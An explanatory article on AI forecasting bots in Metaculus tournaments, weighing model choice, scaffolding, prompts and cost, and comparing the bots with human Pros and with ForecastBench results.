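AI companies charge for reasoning tokens at the same rate as output tokens. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI charges $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Suppose a bot sends a 5,000-token prompt, gets back a 500-token answer, and does this five times for each question. That costs about 8 cents per question. If high effort adds 10,000 reasoning tokens to each run, the cost rises to about 78 cents. For a round of 300 questions, the total rises from about $24 to $234.

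Such prices have influenced which models developers use. According to Metaculus, most entrants in the second quarter of 2025 avoided o3 because of its cost, although it was the best model of that round. When Metaculus offered to pay for developers' model use, few asked for o3. But reasoning doesn't have to be expensive. Metaculus judged two reasoning models, o4-mini at high effort and DeepSeek-R1, to be the most cost-effective models of the round.

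Successful developers spend more. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarizes a fall 2025 survey in which the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50. Winners made about 28 model calls per question, while other entrants made about 7. But those calls usually covered research, forecasting, criticism of draft forecasts and combining the results, so the survey can't show whether developers should put extra spending into longer reasoning, more runs or better research.

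## How much is the model and how much the software around it?

A Metac Bot adds little to its model beyond one news search, one prompt and five runs. Many outside developers add much more, such as repeated searches, tools that open web pages, extra models that criticise a draft forecast, and corrections to the final number. The usual name for this added software is scaffolding. In 2025 Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffolding. By 2026 it was telling developers that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in models.

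### The case for the model

In 2025, Wilson and Bash inferred from the rankings that the model was the most important factor and that better prompts and infrastructure brought marginal gains. In the first four rounds, the best Metac Bot placed 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd, ahead of bots that had taken their developers weeks to build.

But most developers avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost, so few rivals ran the same models. When a plain o1 bot beat an elaborate bot on a cheaper model, o1's advantage over that model was larger than what the elaborate bot's scaffolding added. The result doesn't show how much the same scaffolding would have improved o1, and Wilson and Bash said they were unsure.

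Only one bot, Panshul42, beat plain o3 in the second quarter of 2025, and its score suggests that scaffolding mattered. The bot used six or seven steps of searching to write one report on historical rates and another on the details of the case. It finished with 5,899 points to the o3 bot's 5,131, a lead of about 2 points per question that could easily be luck. However, only one of its five final forecasts came from o3. The rest came from o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, and o3 had clearly outscored all other models among the Metac Bots. The scaffolding, including the mix of models, therefore probably added more than 2 points per question.

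### The same model with and without scaffolding

A better test is to compare an outside bot with the Metac Bot that runs the same model. Metaculus found two striking cases in the first half of 2025. The margins in the last column assume that the two bots' scores are unrelated.

| Outside bot | Model | Its average (95% interval) | Plain bot's average (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twsummerbot, Q1 | GPT-4o | 5.51 (0.42 to 10.61) | −5.53 (−9.60 to −1.46) | 11.0 ± 6.5 |
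| TomL2bot, Q2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.53 (5.15 to 13.91) | 4.59 (−0.41 to 9.60) | 4.9 ± 6.7 |

Twsummerbot came 8th of 45, and the plain GPT-4o bot came 44th. One hobbyist spent two weeks to a month of full-time work on twsummerbot, which made 50 to 100 model calls per question and let the model decide which tools to use. It also used GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o. At Metaculus's rate of 0.9 points a month, an 11-point gain equals about a year of model progress.

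Some of that gap may come from the question types. The first round had only yes/no questions, and the plain bot finished ahead of twsummerbot, which came 8th. Twsummerbot may have handled the new numeric and multiple-choice questions better. It also answered only 263 of the round's 409 valid questions. Twsummerbot stood out among the bots in Metaculus's survey. Most other prize winners either gained little over the equivalent Metac Bot or mixed several models, which ruled out a clean comparison.

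TomL2bot's developer, a former Metaculus employee, had written the original prompts for the Metac Bots. According to Metaculus, the bot was fairly simple. Its developer concentrated on the final prompt, combined several forecasts and capped the probabilities to avoid heavy losses from confident but wrong forecasts. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, it came from careful work on the last step rather than elaborate research.

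### Scaffolding can also make a bot worse

After the results for late 2024 came out, Ozzie Gooen, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, was surprised that many entrants had done worse than Metaculus's own simple bots. He asked whether they'd had access to the template early enough. Metaculus replied that it had been available from the start, that many developers had probably built on it, and that simple designs often win. Gooen suspected that developers were making changes that seemed sensible but hurt their forecasts, and that they had no quick and cheap way to find out.

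Later accounts from developers support him. Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* (2026) collects 37 anonymous replies from the spring survey. One developer came 20th in fall 2025 with a simple bot, then added several layers of processing and fell to about 63rd. Another began with thirteen model roles, including proponents, opponents and analysts, and found that two models worked as well for less money. A third assumed that extra systems "can't exactly hurt", but found that almost all of them were terrible.

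*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) shows how much a prompt alone can worsen forecasts. Lu gave 12 models 464 yes/no questions that Metaculus had asked in the second half of 2024, along with news summaries from AskNews, and took five forecasts per question. With one prompt, Lu asked for a forecast directly, and with the other, Lu asked the model to write a scene, set after the event, in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

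| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |

o3 was far ahead of GPT-4o with the direct prompt but had no lead with the story prompt. A prompt this strange is an extreme case, but it shows that a newer model's advantage depends on a prompt that lets the model use it.

Improving on a decent prompt is much harder. In a 2025 experiment, Metaculus had a program write, test and recombine 100 prompts. Testing against real outcomes would have taken months, so the program scored forecasts by how closely they agreed with the Community Prediction. On this measure a forecast of 50% scores 0, and the highest possible score on the 230 test questions was 38.8. The best new prompt raised GPT-4.1 from 15.0 to 21.5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano from −6.4 to 11.7, while DeepSeek-R1's score fell slightly.

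In live use, the gain for GPT-4.1 disappeared. Over about 350 questions in fall 2025, the bot with the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points and the bot with the standard prompt averaged 4.71. In spring 2026 the optimized bot came 7th among the Metac Bots, while no GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt made the top 12. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the prompt probably made little difference. Metaculus lists outdated Community Predictions among the possible reasons the gain disappeared. Another possible reason is that the program tested single forecasts, while the live bots combine five. Combining forecasts may already correct some of the errors a better prompt would prevent.

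### What changed after mid-2025

The plain bots then lost their place near the top. The best of them came 14th of 134 in fall 2025, though a modified Metac Bot that ran its own series of searches came 10th. In spring 2026 the best plain bot was 18th of 173. All 17 bots above it belonged to outside developers, only one of whom had beaten the best Metac Bot a year earlier. Metaculus concluded from its fall survey of 39 developers that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models.

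Scaffolding can account for a larger share of the differences between entrants' scores even if scaffolding itself doesn't improve. When some entrants ran GPT-4o and others o1, their choice of model led to differences in their scores. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers used a frontier model, so most of the remaining differences had to come from scaffolding or luck.

The top five scaffolded bots of that round beat plain bots running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. TomL2bot gained 5 points and twsummerbot 11, the two ends of the same range. This thin evidence suggests that the best scaffolding helped about as much in early 2025 as it did later. The main change may be that more developers combined it with the best models.

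The spring result also exaggerates the role of scaffolding, because many leading outside bots had switched to GPT-5.4 while the Metac Bots kept their older models. Metaculus attributes the shift since fall 2025 to models becoming better at using scaffolding. That is plausible, since a model has to be fairly reliable to run a long series of searches, but the rankings don't show how much of the shift came from this and how much came from outside bots using newer models.

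### Nine months of progress?

Metaculus's figure of nine months comes from dividing the fall 2025 gains by the monthly trend:

$$\frac{5}{0.9}\approx 5.6,\qquad \frac{8}{0.9}\approx 8.9,\qquad \frac{11}{0.9}\approx 12.2$$

Nine months is thus the middle of a range from about six months to a year. The trend is also uncertain, because different stretches of the leaderboard give rates of 0.7 and 1.3 points a month, and using these rates widens the range to between four and sixteen months.

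These gains are probably overestimated, because Metaculus measured them for the five bots that finished on top. A leading bot's average score typically has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If thirty equally good bots competed with that margin, the top five would beat the average by about 3 points through luck alone. Real bots differ in skill, so the effect is smaller, but it could still account for a month or two of the nine. The figure also describes what the best developers achieved, and an average developer would gain less.

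When Astral Codex Ten used the figure in July 2026, it noted that the estimate was about nine months old and that several insiders thought it understated progress. A few top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. Alexander later estimated that plain models are about six months behind specialised ones, which is lower but still within the range above.

### Which parts of the scaffolding help

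Metaculus surveys developers after each round and checks which features correlate with high scores. The findings vary a lot between rounds. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports the spring 2026 findings.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps its probabilities | +0.48 | −0.03 |
| Calculates base rates | +0.38 | +0.02 |
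| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

The methods differ somewhat, such as in the fall figures for caps and base rates, which cover only prize winners. Even so, the spring results gave little support to the fall results. The spring survey also did not find that combining several forecasts helps (−0.19), although prize winners who did so in the second quarter of 2025 had scored far higher than those who did not. Combining forecasts probably still works, since most bots now do it and the few that don't may be unusual in other ways.

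None of the 33 features in the spring survey passed Metaculus's test for significance. The link between using GPT-5.4 and a bot's average score (0.42) had a p-value of 0.007 on its own, but 0.238 after adjusting for the number of features. Metaculus also warns that the survey covers only about a quarter of the bots, because answering was optional for those who won no prize.

Some developers doubt that newer models forecast better. One blamed a poor season on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident, and argued that AI companies optimise for coding and office work. Another found the latest models little better than their predecessors. A third, however, said that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 helped more than any change of prompt. Metaculus replies that developers rarely have the means to test such impressions properly, and expects its own findings on model choice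 to hold up. In the survey, bots using Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the rest (0.16), which doesn't support the first complaint. But among flagship models, release date was only weakly linked to score (0.14). Most of those models were released within months of each other, so this result reveals little about progress over a year or more.

Metaculus has not found a search provider that is clearly better than the others, though many developers think research is the bottleneck. In spring 2026 it ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 and AskNews 3.23. AskNews scored higher than a bot with no research, but their intervals overlapped. By contrast, in a live test of AIA Forecaster, a specialised system that Metaculus cites, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. Search presumably helps more when more of the answer is already online and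 the bot can find it. A single query may often miss it, so the series of searches that the modified bot ran in fall 2025 is a more promising lead than any choice of provider.

Reliability also affects a bot's score. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot of spring 2026, traced a loss of 80 points to one mistake with units and a loss of about 150 points to ten missed questions. Good scaffolding helps avoid such errors, though avoiding them has little to do with judgement about the future.

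### The bot team against the Pros

In most rounds, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of a team of the ten best bots with those of a team of ten Pros. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the questions both teams answer can't get a bot onto the team. The bot team scored 20.03 points per question below the Pros in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 below them in spring 2026, with a 95% interval for spring 2026 from 4.87 below to 2.37 above.

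This improvement of nearly 19 points, plus or minus 9, is too large to be explained by chance, but it compares the Pros with a changing team of bots, not with single models. Metac Bots made up half the team in early 2025, but the team had three the next quarter and none in spring 2026, so the comparison gradually became one between the Pros and scaffolded bots. Combining bots also helped. The top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored about 2 points below. The best plain model was still about 16 points behind the Pros on the leaderboard in May 2026.

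The two rounds were about nine months apart. At 0.9 points a month, better models would explain roughly 8 of the 19 points. The remaining 10 or so would fit the estimated value of good scaffolding, but the margin of error is 9 points, so the remainder could be much smaller.

An earlier claim that bots were catching up had weaker support. In its report on the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus wrote that the bot team's deficit had shrunk from 11.3 to 8.9 points. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that neither the Pros' lead that quarter nor the improvement was statistically significant. They said readers could easily mistake "not significant" for "almost equal", and asked for more emphasis on the size of the difference. Metaculus conceded that its title had been a bit dramatic. The deficit grew to 17.7 points in the next round. The spring 2026 result is better evidence of a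 close contest because its interval rules out a large lead for the Pros, at least on those 99 questions.

### Why other tests reach different verdicts

| Comparison | Questions | Information | Forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus leaderboard, May 2026 | yes/no, numeric, multiple-choice | one news search | one model, five runs | about 16 points behind the Pros |
| Metaculus bot team, spring 2026 | yes/no, numeric, multiple-choice | developers' choice | ten scaffolded bots | level with the Pros within chance |
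| Lu, 2025 | yes/no | 30 news summaries | one model, five runs | clearly behind experts |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | yes/no | developers' choice, plus market prices | best scaffolded system | likely level with superforecasters |

The verdicts differ mostly by the type of system tested. Single models given a prompt and some news forecast worse than the best humans, while scaffolded systems do about as well as them. Lu's test came a year before the others, and its best model was o3, so newer models would presumably do better on it.

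Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) that ForecastBench has one leaderboard for models given only a prompt and no news, and another that allows any scaffolding. The July 2026 finding of likely parity with superforecasters comes from the open leaderboard. Its top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models.

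ForecastBench's questions also suit AI better than Metaculus's do. Half of them are generated automatically from data series such as inflation rates and share prices, where looking up past values helps a lot. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before they did so on questions from prediction markets. ForecastBench also has no multiple-choice questions, on which Metaculus's bots have usually been weakest against the Pros.

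On the market questions, entrants on the open leaderboard receive the current market price, and copying it is a good strategy. In 2025 GPT-4.5 led the language models on these questions, but its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so it had not shown much forecasting ability of its own. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that outranks the superforecasters on market questions may therefore only be staying slightly closer to the market price.

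A bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, also competed in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. It came 6th among the bots, but all ten Pros scored higher than it did on the 99 questions they had in common. Its interval was wide enough to overlap with theirs, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

Plain bots can still do well in a long contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) lists rankings from a year-long forecasting contest with 2,975 mostly human entrants. GreeneiBot2, the heavily scaffolded bot that later won the spring tournament, came 9th, and the plain o1 bot came 11th.
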